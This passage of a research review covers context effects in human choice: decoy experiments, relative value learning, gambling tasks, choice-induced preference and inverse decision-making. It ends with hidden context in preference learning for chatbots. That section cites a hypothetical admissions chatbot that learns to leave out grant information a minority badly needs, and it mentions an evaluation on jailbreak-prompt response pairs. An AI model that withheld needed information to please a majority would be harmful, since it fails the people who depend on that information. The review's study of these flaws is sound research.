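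The two models make different predictions about someone who has never seen the decoy before. In Ahmad and Yu's model, the decoy's ratings alone can make the safer car more attractive. In Srivastava and Schrater's demonstration, the decoy makes salmon more attractive only if the diner has a history of choosing salmon over the decoy, or if the modeller supplies one.

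## Experiments that vary the menu or the history

When Srivastava and Schrater explained context effects, they specified the diner's history themselves. An experimenter can change the menu, or give people different histories in the laboratory and then offer everyone the same choice. The most useful experiments are those in which learning by counting wins leads to a different choice than other ways of learning would.

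### Bidding to avoid a shock

In *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering*, Vlaev, Seymour and colleagues (2009) tested the common assumption that people have a stable trade-off between discomfort and money. Participants felt electric shocks and bid in an auction to avoid more of them. If the trade-off were stable, the price they would pay to avoid a medium shock wouldn't depend on the other shocks in the session, but they bid much more when the other shocks were weak.

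This rules out a fixed price for each level of pain, but it doesn't show that people count how often a shock was the worst one. Someone who compares each shock with the recent average, or judges it by its place in the recent range, would bid the same way.

Changing how much the shocks differ in intensity while keeping their rank order could distinguish these explanations. Suppose one group gets medium shocks mixed with slightly weaker ones, and another gets medium shocks mixed with barely noticeable ones. The medium shock is the worst in both groups, so counting predicts equal bids, while comparison with the average predicts higher bids in the second group.

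### Does the attraction effect replicate?

The attraction effect is the best-known result of changing a menu, but researchers haven't always been able to reproduce it. According to *The Limits of Attraction*, it appears when every attribute is a number in a table, but usually not when people taste the product or see a photograph of it. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, found reliable effects in only 11 of 91 attempts. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2021), in *A zero attraction effect in naturalistic choice*, found no attraction effect when they offered people real films.

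Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who first reported the effect in 1982, replied that it should appear only when people notice that the decoy is worse than one of the other options and don't already have a strong preference between the main two.

Nisheeth Srivastava and Narayanan Srinivasan argue that an existing preference can also distort the measurement. Their abstract in MathPsych's *Context & Consistency* concerns a common design that compares two menus of three options. The menus share two main options, and the decoy resembles a different one on each menu. Experimenters place the decoys symmetrically, assuming a particular trade-off between the attributes. If a participant's trade-off is different, the decoys aren't symmetrical for that person. In simulations, this mismatch led to both false positives and false negatives.

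For example, suppose a diner orders salmon eight times as often as steak, whatever else is on the menu, so no decoy affects her preference between them. She never orders a small salmon, but she orders a small steak as often as a large one.

When the decoy is the small salmon, she orders salmon 88.9 percent of the time and steak 11.1 percent. When it is the small steak, she orders salmon 80 percent of the time and each of the two steaks 10 percent. Averaged over the two menus, the dish that resembles the decoy gets 49.4 percent of her orders and the other main dish gets 45.6 percent. This looks like an attraction effect of almost four percentage points.

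If she ordered the small salmon as often as the large steak and never ordered the small steak, the two averages would swap. The same measure could then hide a real effect. If she liked the two main dishes equally, the averages would match whichever decoy she preferred.

This matters for the relative desirability model, which implies that most people arrive with preferences from their own choice histories. Experimenters testing the model with decoys should first measure each person's preference between the main options. A group average near 50 percent isn't enough, because half the participants could strongly prefer one option and half the other.

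### Reading about hotels before choosing one

Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, varied what people thought about before they saw the menu. Students chose a hotel for a beach holiday from a menu of two or three. The third hotel, when included, was a decoy, worse than one of the others on every attribute.

Before choosing, some students in the third study read a list of features that hotels might have, such as an indoor pool or a swim-up bar. In the fourth study, some wrote their own list. The others read only a short description of each type of attribute. The table shows the share who chose the hotel the decoy was meant to help, leaving out the nine students who chose the decoy.

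| Study and preparation | Two hotels | Three hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Study 3, short descriptions only | 55.2% | 79.2% |
| Study 3, read a list of features | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Study 4, short descriptions only | 56.3% | 76.4% |
| Study 4, wrote their own list | 58.1% | 60.8% |

The decoy raised the hotel's share by 20 percentage points or more among students who read only the short descriptions, but it made little difference among students who had seen or written a list. The hotels were described in words, so the effect isn't confined to tables of numbers.

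In Study 3, though, reading the list raised the hotel's share to 82 percent even without a decoy. The decoy may have failed because these students already preferred the hotel, which is the problem Srivastava and Srinivasan describe. Study 4 is more convincing because the shares without a decoy were almost equal.

The samples were small. The percentages imply groups of 24 to 29 students in Study 3 and 31 to 55 in Study 4. The list reduced the decoy's effect by 31 points in Study 3, with a standard error of about 17, and by 17 points in Study 4, with a standard error of about 15. Neither result is conclusive alone, but combining them gives a reduction of about 24 points with a standard error of 11, which is moderate evidence that the lists helped.

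Carlson and Bond think that people automatically form opinions about features as they read, such as liking indoor pools, and later use these opinions to compare hotels. In a follow-up, 89 students rated features slightly faster if they had seen them before, taking 4.41 seconds instead of 4.55.

The technique also seemed to weaken effects that did not depend on the menu. In one study, 204 students chose between an average destination and one with both very good and very bad features. Without a list, 64 percent preferred the average destination when asked which reservation to keep, compared with 44 percent when asked which to cancel. With a list, the figures were 64 and 60 percent.

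The relative desirability model can't account for the effect of the lists, because the students hadn't chosen or rejected any hotel while reading them, so the records of wins and losses were unchanged. The results suggest that people can build preferences from opinions about features as well as from earlier choices.

### Options that people learn in pairs

Experiments that assign a history test the model more directly. Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, had people learn about abstract symbols in fixed pairs. Each symbol had its own probability of giving a small reward. After every choice, participants saw the outcomes of both symbols, so they had equal information about each. The researchers then changed the pairings without warning.

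In the first two experiments, with 30 and 24 people, one pair of symbols had one that gave a reward 70 percent of the time and another that did so 50 percent of the time. In a second pair, the rates were 50 and 30 percent. When participants chose between the better symbols from each pair for the first time, they showed no preference, although one gave rewards much more often. They also showed no preference between the two worse symbols.

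Participants also learned about two symbols that each gave a reward 70 percent of the time. One was paired with a symbol that gave a reward 20 percent of the time, and the other with a symbol that did so 50 percent of the time. When people chose between the two 70 percent symbols, they tended to prefer the one with the weaker partner. Confusion over the sudden change can't explain this preference, because it ran in a consistent direction.

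In the third experiment, with 21 people, following this tendency meant choosing the symbol that gave rewards less often. Symbol A gave a reward 60 percent of the time and was paired with a symbol that gave one 10 percent of the time. Symbol C gave a reward 80 percent of the time and was paired with a symbol that gave one 70 percent of the time. In their first choice between A and C, people tended to take A.

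For these new pairs, the desirability score doesn't depend on how the agent judges the context. Each symbol has appeared in only one pair, so its score is its win frequency there, whatever weight that pair gets. The modeller still has to decide what counts as a win. A symbol could win whenever it gives a reward, or when it does better than its partner, with half a win for a tie.

| New pair | Reward rates | Wins against the partner | What people preferred |
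|---|---|---|---|
| Better symbols, experiments 1 and 2 | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.60 and 0.60 | Neither |
| Worse symbols, experiments 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.40 and 0.40 | Neither |
| Equal symbols, experiments 1 and 2 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.75 and 0.60 | The first |
| A and C, experiment 3 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.75 and 0.55 | The first |

Only the comparison with the partner gives the right answer in every row. This counts against the 2015 version of the model, in which an option only has to be acceptable. If any reward is acceptable, that version predicts that C should beat A. The results fit the 2012 version better because it marks the best option in each context.

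In the four-option record, the score ranked an option that had been offered alongside weak alternatives above a better one that had been offered alongside strong alternatives. Participants in the third experiment made the same mistake, so this flaw can make the score better at describing people.

Klein and colleagues instead explain their results by proposing that people learn the average difference between the two symbols' rewards. But when every outcome is either one reward or none, a symbol's win frequency against its partner is always one half plus half the difference in their reward rates. For A it is 0.5 + (0.6 − 0.1)/2 = 0.75, and for C it is 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.7)/2 = 0.55. The experiments therefore can't distinguish learning a difference from counting wins.

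These results do count against the idea that people learn each symbol's reward rate separately. They also count against a simple form of range adaptation, in which people rescale each reward relative to the lowest and highest they have seen in that pair. Every pair had the same range, from nothing to one reward, so rescaling would leave the reward rates unchanged and people would still value C above A.

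The researchers scanned participants in the second experiment and found a matching signal in the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward. Activity rose when the chosen symbol gave a reward and fell when the unchosen one did. They also expected lower activity when people had learned to value their chosen symbol highly. The effect was in that direction but wasn't significant after statistical correction, so the claim that the signal had every expected feature is too strong.

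### The better option of a poor pair

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) used rewards of different sizes to test whether people prefer the better option of a poor pair to the worse option of a rich pair. Their study, *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, had 60 participants. In the rich pair, one symbol paid €1 on 75 percent of trials and the other on 25 percent. In the poor pair, the probabilities were the same but the prize was 10 cents. Two other pairs involved losses of the same sizes.

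After learning, participants chose between all possible pairs of symbols without seeing any results. The worse symbol of the rich pair was worth 25 cents on average, while the better symbol of the poor pair was worth 7.5 cents. Yet people chose the 7.5-cent symbol in 71 percent of the test choices that included it, and the 25-cent symbol in only 41 percent. These rates cover all pairings, but Bavard and colleagues found that people also preferred the 7.5-cent symbol when the two were paired with each other.

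Participants also preferred a symbol that lost 10 cents a quarter of the time over one that won 10 cents just as often. The losing symbol had been the better one in its pair, while the winning symbol had been the worse one in its pair.

An agent that learned average payoffs would make neither mistake, but one that counted how often each symbol beat its partner would make both, because the better symbol of every pair has a win frequency of 0.75 and the worse one 0.25. Full rescaling gives the same values if it treats avoiding a loss as a success. The design therefore can't distinguish counting wins from rescaling rewards.

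Neither fits the results completely. With scores of 0.75 and 0.25, the four better symbols should be equally popular, and so should the four worse ones. In fact people strongly preferred symbols that brought gains to those that brought losses. The model that fit best used a weighted average of the actual payoff and the rescaled one:

value = ω × rescaled payoff + (1 − ω) × actual payoff

With ω at 0.5 and payoffs in euros, the better symbol of the poor pair is worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.41, and the worse symbol of the rich pair is worth 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25. The better symbol of the poor pair has the higher value whenever ω is above about 0.26. The fitted ω averaged 0.50 across participants, so people seem to have kept some information about actual payoffs, which a score based only on wins loses.

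The weight on relative payoffs was higher in the second experiment, where participants saw both outcomes on half the trials. It was also higher in people who correctly reported that the symbols came in fixed pairs and how many pairs there were. This fits the idea that people learn to recognize contexts from the options in them. But the link was weak, explaining about 11 percent of the variation between people, and it doesn't show that recognizing the pairs caused the relative learning.

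People with a higher ω chose better within the 10-cent pairs but worse when symbols were paired in new ways. This is partly a result of the analysis, since the researchers estimated ω from the same choices. But *Two sides of the same coin* (Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri, 2021) reports an experiment that points to the same trade-off. Conditions that made learning within pairs easier also made mistakes with new pairings more common. People tended to choose a symbol worth 0.75 points on average over one worth 2.5 points, because the first had been the better symbol in its original pair.

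### Repeating choices or rescaling rewards

A simpler explanation is that people repeat what they have often done. When a symbol is clearly better than its partner, people choose it more often, and this habit may carry over to new pairs. In Klein and colleagues' third experiment, people learned to choose A over a partner at 10 percent more easily than they learned to choose C over one at 70 percent.

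Klein and colleagues tested this in their first two experiments by trying to predict a person's first choice in a new pair from how often that person had chosen each symbol before. They found no clear effect, but they had few participants, and each person made only one first choice per new pair, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

A study from November 2025 reached the opposite conclusion with much more data. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, ran nine new tasks with 351 people and reanalysed six earlier datasets, including some from the 2017 and 2018 studies. Their model learns the average reward of each option in the ordinary way. It also gives each option a repetition bias, which changes after every choice in that context:

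new bias = old bias + η × (choice − old bias)

Here choice is 1 if the person took the option and 0 if they passed it over, and η sets how fast the bias changes. The model adds the bias to the estimated reward and favours the option with the higher total. It fit the data better than every other model the researchers tested, including those based on relative values and several kinds of rescaling. People also rated options they had chosen more often as more valuable, and their ratings of those options varied less.

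This is the strongest experimental support so far for part of the relative desirability model. The repetition bias is a win frequency for each context, in which every choice counts as a win and older choices count less and less. Srivastava and Schrater also assumed that a choice counts whatever the reason for it, even if the option was just the closest one.

But the bias alone can't explain the participants' choices. An agent that counted only its own choices would tend to repeat its first one, and would have no reason to switch to the symbol that gave more rewards. Participants did learn to choose the better symbols, so they must have used the rewards as well. The successful model therefore includes the kind of reward estimate that Srivastava and Schrater wanted to do without.

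Cause and effect are also hard to separate. People choose a symbol more often when they think it is better, so frequent choice may reflect a high relative value rather than cause a later preference. Wagner and colleagues reduced this problem in some of their analyses by comparing options that had equal average rewards and equal advantages over their partners. An experimenter could go further by telling people which symbol to take on each trial while showing everyone the same outcomes. If repetition matters, people should later prefer the symbols they had to take more often.

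Other comparisons have been closer. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, proposed that people give themselves an internal reward for picking the best option available and combine it with the money they receive. In one dataset, range adaptation best described about 52 percent of participants and the internal reward about 45 percent. The internal reward is 1 or 0, so it resembles the pointer that marks the best option in the 2012 model.

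Contexts with three options can separate counting from rescaling more clearly. Suppose three symbols give about 86, 50 and 14 points. Rescaling puts the middle one halfway between the others, at (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5. If only the best symbol counts as a win, the middle one scores zero, the same as the worst.

Bavard and Palminteri used such contexts in 2023 and got their best fit by raising the rescaled value to a power. This makes the distinction less sharp, because a large enough power pushes the middle value towards zero. A power of 3, for example, lowers it from 0.5 to 0.125. *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* (2026) also combines two kinds of rescaling, one based on all the outcomes in the task and the other on the current trial. But it assumes this mixture, so it isn't separate evidence for it.

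Language models can make similar mistakes. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) tested four models on five of these tasks in March and April 2024, describing the options as slot machines and listing all the past outcomes in the prompt. Adding explicit comparisons between the outcomes of each round raised accuracy from 75 to 82 percent within the original groups but lowered it from 77 to 73 percent in the later test. In one version, GPT-4 had to choose between a machine that paid $18 on average and had been the better of its pair, and one that paid $21 and had been the worse. It chose the $21 machine only once in 57 runs. The mistake doesn't require forgetting past outcomes, since they were all in the prompt. Current models are much newer and may behave differently.

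### Frequent gains or larger gains

Counting wins should also lead people to prefer an option that usually does slightly better over one that occasionally does much better. Experiments with decks of cards test this. In the Iowa gambling task, which Antoine Bechara and colleagues introduced in 1994, players draw from four decks. Every card in deck B pays $100, but one card in ten also costs $1,250. Every card in deck D pays $50, and one in ten also costs $250. Over ten cards, a player loses $250 with deck B and gains $250 with deck D.

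Many healthy players keep choosing deck B, although the task's designers expected them to learn to avoid it. Decks B and D both bring a gain on nine out of ten cards, so players who only counted gains would find them equally attractive. Counting gains could explain why players like B more than its average payoff warrants, but not why they would prefer it to D.

The Soochow gambling task separates the frequency of gains from the average payoff more cleanly. Chiu, Lin and colleagues (2008) described it in *Immediate gain is long-term loss*. The table shows two of the four decks.

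| Deck | Four cards in five | One card in five | Total over five cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gain $200 | Lose $1,050 | Lose $250 |
| C | Lose $200 | Gain $1,050 | Gain $250 |

The other two decks follow the same pattern with different amounts. Players preferred the decks with frequent gains, although those decks lost money overall. If each gain counts as a win and each loss as a failure, the win frequency is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for C, so the desirability score predicts this preference.

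A utility function can predict it too if large amounts matter less than their size suggests. Suppose a gain or loss feels as large as its square root. Deck A's four gains then add up to about 57, while its one loss counts for about 32, so A seems better than it is. Increasing the rare loss to $10,000 would distinguish the explanations. The loss would then count for 100 and make A unattractive, but the win frequency would still be 0.8.

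Experiments with pairs of options give similar results. Hayes and colleagues cite work by Hayes and Wedell in which people sometimes preferred an option with a lower average payoff because it usually gave the better outcome. The language models did the same. This is harder to explain as learning the average difference between two rewards, because a few large differences should then outweigh many small ones.

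### Choice as a cause or a sign

Egan, Santos and Bloom tested children and capuchin monkeys that had seemed to like three colours equally. The children and monkeys tended to avoid a colour they had earlier rejected, which suggested that rejecting an option had made them like it less.

The economist Keith Chen replied that this could happen without any change of preference. Tests of equal liking can miss small differences. Suppose a monkey slightly prefers some colours to others, and that all six rankings of A, B and C are equally likely. If it chooses A over B, only three rankings remain, from best to worst:

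- A, B, C
- A, C, B
- C, A, B

C ranks above B in two of the three rankings. The monkey should therefore choose C over B with probability 2/3, although its ranking hasn't changed. Its first choice is evidence that B ranks low, so C is more likely to rank above B.

In another condition, Egan and colleagues had the experimenter decide which of the first two options the participant got. These participants didn't later avoid the option they hadn't been given. This result doesn't answer Chen's argument, because the experimenter's decision isn't evidence of what the participant prefers.

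The figure of 2/3 assumes that the monkey always follows its ranking. Suppose instead that it picks the colour it prefers with probability q in each choice, independently of the other choices. B is equally likely to rank last, second or first, and in these cases the probability that both A and C are chosen over B is q², q(1 − q) and (1 − q)². Averaging these and dividing by 1/2, the probability that the monkey chooses A over B in the first place, gives

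P(C over B, given A over B) = 2(1 − q + q²)/3

This is 2/3 when q is 1, 0.56 when q is 0.8, and 0.5 when the monkey picks at random. A rate below 2/3 could therefore still include a real effect of choosing, but the experimenter could detect it only by knowing how consistent the monkey's choices were.

Blind choices avoid the problem because they can't reveal an existing preference. In *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010) let children and capuchins choose between options they couldn't see. Both groups still went on to avoid the option they had apparently rejected. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* (Silver et al., 2020) reports a similar effect in infants.

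In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) led adults to believe they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed on a screen too briefly to read. The screen showed meaningless symbols, and the researchers assigned the destinations afterwards. People later rated the destinations they thought they had chosen more highly than before. Their ratings didn't rise in this way when a computer made the choice.

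These experiments show that choosing can change a preference as well as reveal it, as the relative desirability model requires. They don't show that the change comes from people counting their past choices, because cognitive dissonance theory predicts the same results.

Varying the length of the record could help separate the counting and dissonance explanations. If every option starts with one imagined win and one imagined loss, a single rejection lowers the score of an unfamiliar option from 0.5 to 0.33, but lowers the score of an option with ten wins and ten losses only from 0.5 to 0.48. An experimenter could give people short or long records with different toys, each with equal numbers of wins and losses, and then have them reject one toy blindly. Counting predicts a much smaller change for the familiar toys, while dissonance gives no obvious reason for the effect to shrink in that proportion.

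## Learning another agent's desires from its choices

A friend who watches the diner order salmon can't tell how much she enjoyed it, but he can ask what else she could have ordered. He learns something about her tastes if she turned down steak and chicken, but nothing if salmon was the only dish left. After a single order, the desirability score is the same in both cases, because salmon was available once and chosen once.

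Inverse decision-making takes account of it. The observer assumes a rule by which preferences produce choices, then uses Bayes' rule to work back from a choice to the preferences behind it. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether people reason about each other in this way. In their version, an option's utility U is the sum of the utilities of its parts, and a person chooses it with probability proportional to e^U, as in Luce's model. The observer then calculates

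P(utilities | choice, menu) = P(choice | utilities, menu) × P(utilities) / P(choice | menu)

The denominator is the probability of the choice averaged over all the preferences the person might have. Dividing by it corrects for choices that almost anyone would make.

### What the rejected dishes reveal

Suppose the friend thinks each dish is worth either 1 or 2 to the diner, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and she chooses salmon over steak. If salmon is worth 2 to her, she chooses it with probability 0.731 when steak is worth 1 and 0.5 when steak is worth 2, which averages 0.639. If salmon is worth only 1, the average is 0.408. The probability that salmon is worth 2 therefore rises from 0.4 to

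0.4 × 0.639 / (0.4 × 0.639 + 0.6 × 0.408) = 0.51

The table repeats the calculation for other menus.

| What she chose | What she turned down | Probability that salmon is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Salmon | Nothing | 0.40 |
| Salmon with soup | Steak | 0.45 |
| Salmon | Steak | 0.51 |
| Salmon | Steak, or chicken | 0.56 |
| Salmon | A plate with both steak and chicken | 0.58 |

She gave up the same two foods in the last two rows, but a plate with both was harder to turn down. When she orders salmon with soup, she may want the soup. If every option had included salmon, the probability would have stayed at 0.40 whatever she chose.

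### Ranking 47 choices

Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, had already compared a nearly identical model with children's inferences about 11 choices. Jern and colleagues asked 85 university students about 47 choices. Each card showed a choice with one to five options, and the chosen option always included an item X. For about half the students, the items were candies, and these students ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked X. For the others, the items were electric shocks, and these students judged how well the chooser tolerated X.

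The researchers compared the average rankings with several models. A correlation of 1 means a model put the choices in the same order as the students did.

| Model | Candies | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse decision-making | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Only how likely the choice is if X is the favourite | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| Only how surprising the choice is | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Weighted features, tested on new choices | 0.77 | 0.69 |
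| Weighted features with a penalty for complexity, tested on new choices | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The second and third models each use only part of Bayes' rule, and neither part is enough. For example, someone offered a single bag of candy is certain to take it, so the second model counts this as strong evidence that they like X.

The feature-based models don't assume any rule of choice. They predict the ranking from up to ten features of the choice, such as how many items the person received and how many they gave up. With candies, the inverse model did better than all ten features, even when the researchers fitted the features' weights to the same rankings. With shocks, two fitted features were enough to beat the inverse model. The researchers didn't fit the inverse model to the rankings, but even with a penalty for complexity, the features did almost as well as it did for shocks. A single feature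 beat the inverse model for 21 of the 39 students in the shock analysis, although the best feature differed from student to student. Many of the students may therefore have been using shortcuts.

The inverse model also had one clear failure with candies. A choice provides no information about X if there was only one option or if every option included X, so the model ranks these cases equally. Students ranked the one-option cases lower, perhaps because it was more obvious that nobody had made a choice.

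A second experiment, with 160 people online, asked which of two people liked candy X more in a case that an earlier theory couldn't settle. Lee chose a bag with X and one other candy over two bags of two candies each. Rachel chose a bag with only X over two bags of one candy each. Lee gave up more, but he might have wanted the other candy in his bag. With the figures from the salmon example, the probability that X is worth 2 is 0.545 for Lee and 0.556 for Rachel. The 20 people who judged this pair also tended to think that Rachel liked X more. Jern and Kemp, in *Decision factors that support preference learning*, point out that some of these inferences reverse when the options are shocks instead of candies, since someone who accepts two shocks instead of one probably finds both tolerable.

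In these experiments, the researchers invented the choosers, so there were no true preferences to check the answers against. The close match with the model is good evidence about how people infer preferences, but it doesn't show how often those inferences are right.

### Pooling choices from different contexts

The friend's calculation assumes that the diner has one set of utilities. If he watches her in cafés and steakhouses without noting which kind of restaurant she is in, he will treat her switches between salmon and steak as noise. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, and developers use these comparisons to train a model that scores responses. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The comparisons come from many people, and the scoring model is usually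 trained without information about who made each one.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the learner's data. It proves that a learner that fits the Bradley–Terry model to data with hidden context ranks the options by their Borda count, which is an option's average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in an equivalent way.

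The proof assumes a finite number of options, unlimited data, and pairs drawn at random, so that every pair comes up equally often. It also assumes that the learner can give each option any score. A penalty on large scores guarantees that a best fit exists, but the result also holds without the penalty whenever there is a best fit. Under these conditions, an option's Borda count is its win frequency.

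Their proof of a related result includes a numerical example, shown here with dishes in place of letters. Each dish's value depends on the occasion, and the learner doesn't know which kind of occasion it is.

| Dish | 60% of occasions | 30% of occasions | 10% of occasions | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oysters | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Salmon | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.65 |
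| Chicken | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |

Oysters have by far the highest average value, and the diner chooses them over each of the other dishes 60 percent of the time. Salmon has a higher Borda count than oysters because she chooses it over chicken 90 percent of the time. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each option as tying with itself, which changes the figures but not the order.) The fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts that she will choose salmon over oysters 54 percent of the time, but she actually does so 40 percent of the time.

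The order also depends on how often each pair comes up. If the diner chose between oysters and salmon more than one and a half times as often as between each of the other pairs, the fitted model would rank oysters first. Ranking by win frequency would change at the same point. This is a milder form of the problem of unequal rivals, since salmon leads because of its record against chicken.

### When comparisons can't reveal the average

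The Borda count depends only on how the options rank on each occasion. Oysters would have the same count if they were worth 4 on good occasions instead of 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger of ignoring how strong preferences are with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs. They also note that giving more weight to the strongest preferences could be dangerous in other settings.

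The Borda count does rank options by average utility if the hidden context makes each option's utility vary around its average independently and with the same distribution. Small differences between two options' deviations must also be possible. Noise drawn independently from one normal distribution meets these conditions. The dishes in the example don't, because the value of oysters varies much more than that of chicken.

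As with lopsided noise, how often each option wins may not reveal which has the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of analysing the comparisons can avoid this in general, even with unlimited data. For example, if salmon is always worth 0 and steak is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1, steak has the higher average utility. If steak is instead equally likely to be worth 1 or −3, salmon has the higher average. In both cases, each dish wins half the time.

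People who know how the system works may also have a reason to answer dishonestly. Someone who likes salmon best and oysters second can help salmon by claiming to prefer chicken to oysters.

### Learning a range of values

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to estimate a distribution of possible values for each option instead of a single score. One version estimates a mean μ and standard deviation σ, and gives the probability of choosing a over b as

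P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values. An option with a wide distribution is one on which people or criteria seem to disagree. A cautious system can then judge each option by a value near the bottom of its distribution.

They tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They then gave the trained models 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often each model preferred the harmful response, and how often it agreed with people about which of two ordinary responses was more helpful.

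| Model trained on both kinds of judgement | Preferred harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, judged cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both new models, which estimate distributions, did worse than the standard one until the researchers added caution. The cautious ten-value model ranked the harmful response higher in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. The other cautious model did so in 38, and its difference from the standard model could be chance. Both cautious models lost about two percentage points of accuracy.

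The models also detected the hidden context. For each model, the researchers estimated how much of the variation in value the responses could explain. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness judgements alone and 0.77 for harmlessness judgements alone, but 0.53 for both together.

The test was partly artificial because the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They did this to hide the context. Most prompts in the original harmlessness set were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, so a model could infer from the prompt which standard applied. Because the method learns only from comparisons, it would also give the same estimates for both versions of the steak example, although steak is worth more than salmon in one and less in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the estimated distributions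 will be accurate.

Later work has found further limits. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) cites two earlier findings. Ge and colleagues found in 2026 that sparse comparisons from a population lack information a learner needs to take inequality into account, and Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that ignoring ties makes learning from comparisons less accurate. Flanigan and Si's own result concerns a problem that arises even when all the answers come from one person.

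### Priorities about whole rules

Flanigan and Si consider someone who is helping to design a decision rule, which assigns an outcome to every case that might come up. The person has several priorities, with weights that add up to 1. Each priority j ranks every possible rule F by a utility u_j(F).

A pairwise question concerns a single case x, and asks whether the rule should choose outcome y or outcome y′ there. But a priority's answer may depend on what the rule does in other cases. For each possible background rule F, the priority's support for y is

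Δ = u_j(F with y in case x) − u_j(F with y′ in case x)

For each priority, the person combines these differences across all background rules into one number. Flanigan and Si allow many ways of combining them, such as the average or the maximum, as long as every background rule counts in the same way and, when all the differences are equal, the result is that same number. The person then uses the weights to add up the evidence for y and for y′ across priorities. The more the evidence for y exceeds the evidence for y′, the more likely the person is to answer y.

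In the simplest example, a rule decides which of two people, here called Ann and Ben, gets each of two goods. Under an egalitarian priority, a rule has a utility of 1 if each person gets one good and 0 if one person gets both. If the second good goes to Ben, giving the first to Ann has a utility 1 higher than giving it to Ben. If the second goes to Ann, giving the first to Ben has a utility 1 higher. These two cases cancel out when someone asks only who should get the first good.

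Flanigan and Si call a priority perfectly inseparable if this happens for every question, with exactly half of the background rules supporting one outcome and half supporting the other by the same amount. They prove that removing all such priorities and rescaling the remaining weights doesn't change the person's pattern of answers, except perhaps how noisy the answers are. The weight of a perfectly inseparable priority could therefore be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1. A learner can't narrow this range even with unlimited answers and the knowledge that the person may have the priority.

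This can lead to a very bad rule. Suppose the person weights equality at 0.9 and helping relatives at 0.1, and Ann is a relative. A rule that gives each person one good has a weighted utility of 0.95, while a rule that gives Ann both has 0.1. But the pairwise answers reflect only the family priority, so a standard learner would give both goods to Ann.

Priorities that don't cancel out exactly can also mislead a learner. Suppose the person wants Ann to get 60 percent of the goods and Ben 40 percent, and the utility of a rule is minus the sum of the squared departures from these shares. Giving each person one good has a utility of −0.02, giving both to Ann has −0.32, and giving both to Ben has −0.72. If the second good goes to Ben, giving the first to Ann is better by 0.70. If the second goes to Ann, giving the first to Ben is better by 0.30. On average, giving the first good to Ann is better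 by 0.20, and the same is true for the second good. A learner that treats the questions separately can fit these answers perfectly, yet it will choose to give Ann everything.

The proof assumes that people give every background rule equal weight, including rules that nobody would adopt. But someone who expects the second good to go to Ben will probably answer "Ann" for the first. The egalitarian priority then affects the answer, but the learner may mistake it for favouritism. Flanigan and Si don't test which backgrounds people have in mind. The result also requires people to always answer decisively. Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in 18 of 20 interviews from an earlier study of kidney allocation. In their simulations, learning was often faster when people could report that they were torn or indifferent. They suggest asking people directly about their priorities and using the answers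 to interpret the comparisons, but leave the details to future work.

### Recording the context

The desirability score avoids some of these problems because it keeps a separate record for each context. Suppose the diner's memory separates the three kinds of occasion in the oysters example, and every pair of dishes has come up equally often in each. On the most common kind of occasion, oysters have a win frequency of 1, salmon 0.5 and chicken 0. If tonight's menu doesn't change her beliefs about the occasion, the scores are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.25, the same as the Borda counts, and she orders salmon. If the menu raises her probability for the most common kind from 0.6 to above about 0.64, and the other two stay in a 3 to 1 ratio, she orders oysters.

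When she is unsure of the context, she still chooses salmon, even though oysters are worth more than twice as much on average. She does this because her record of wins doesn't include how much better one dish is than another.

Inferring the context also requires some clue to it in the options. The original chatbot data contained one, since the prompts usually showed whether a judge was assessing helpfulness or harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that ordinary scoring models used this clue without any special method. But if two people disagree about the same pair of responses, the pair doesn't show who made which judgement, so the learner needs a record of who answered.

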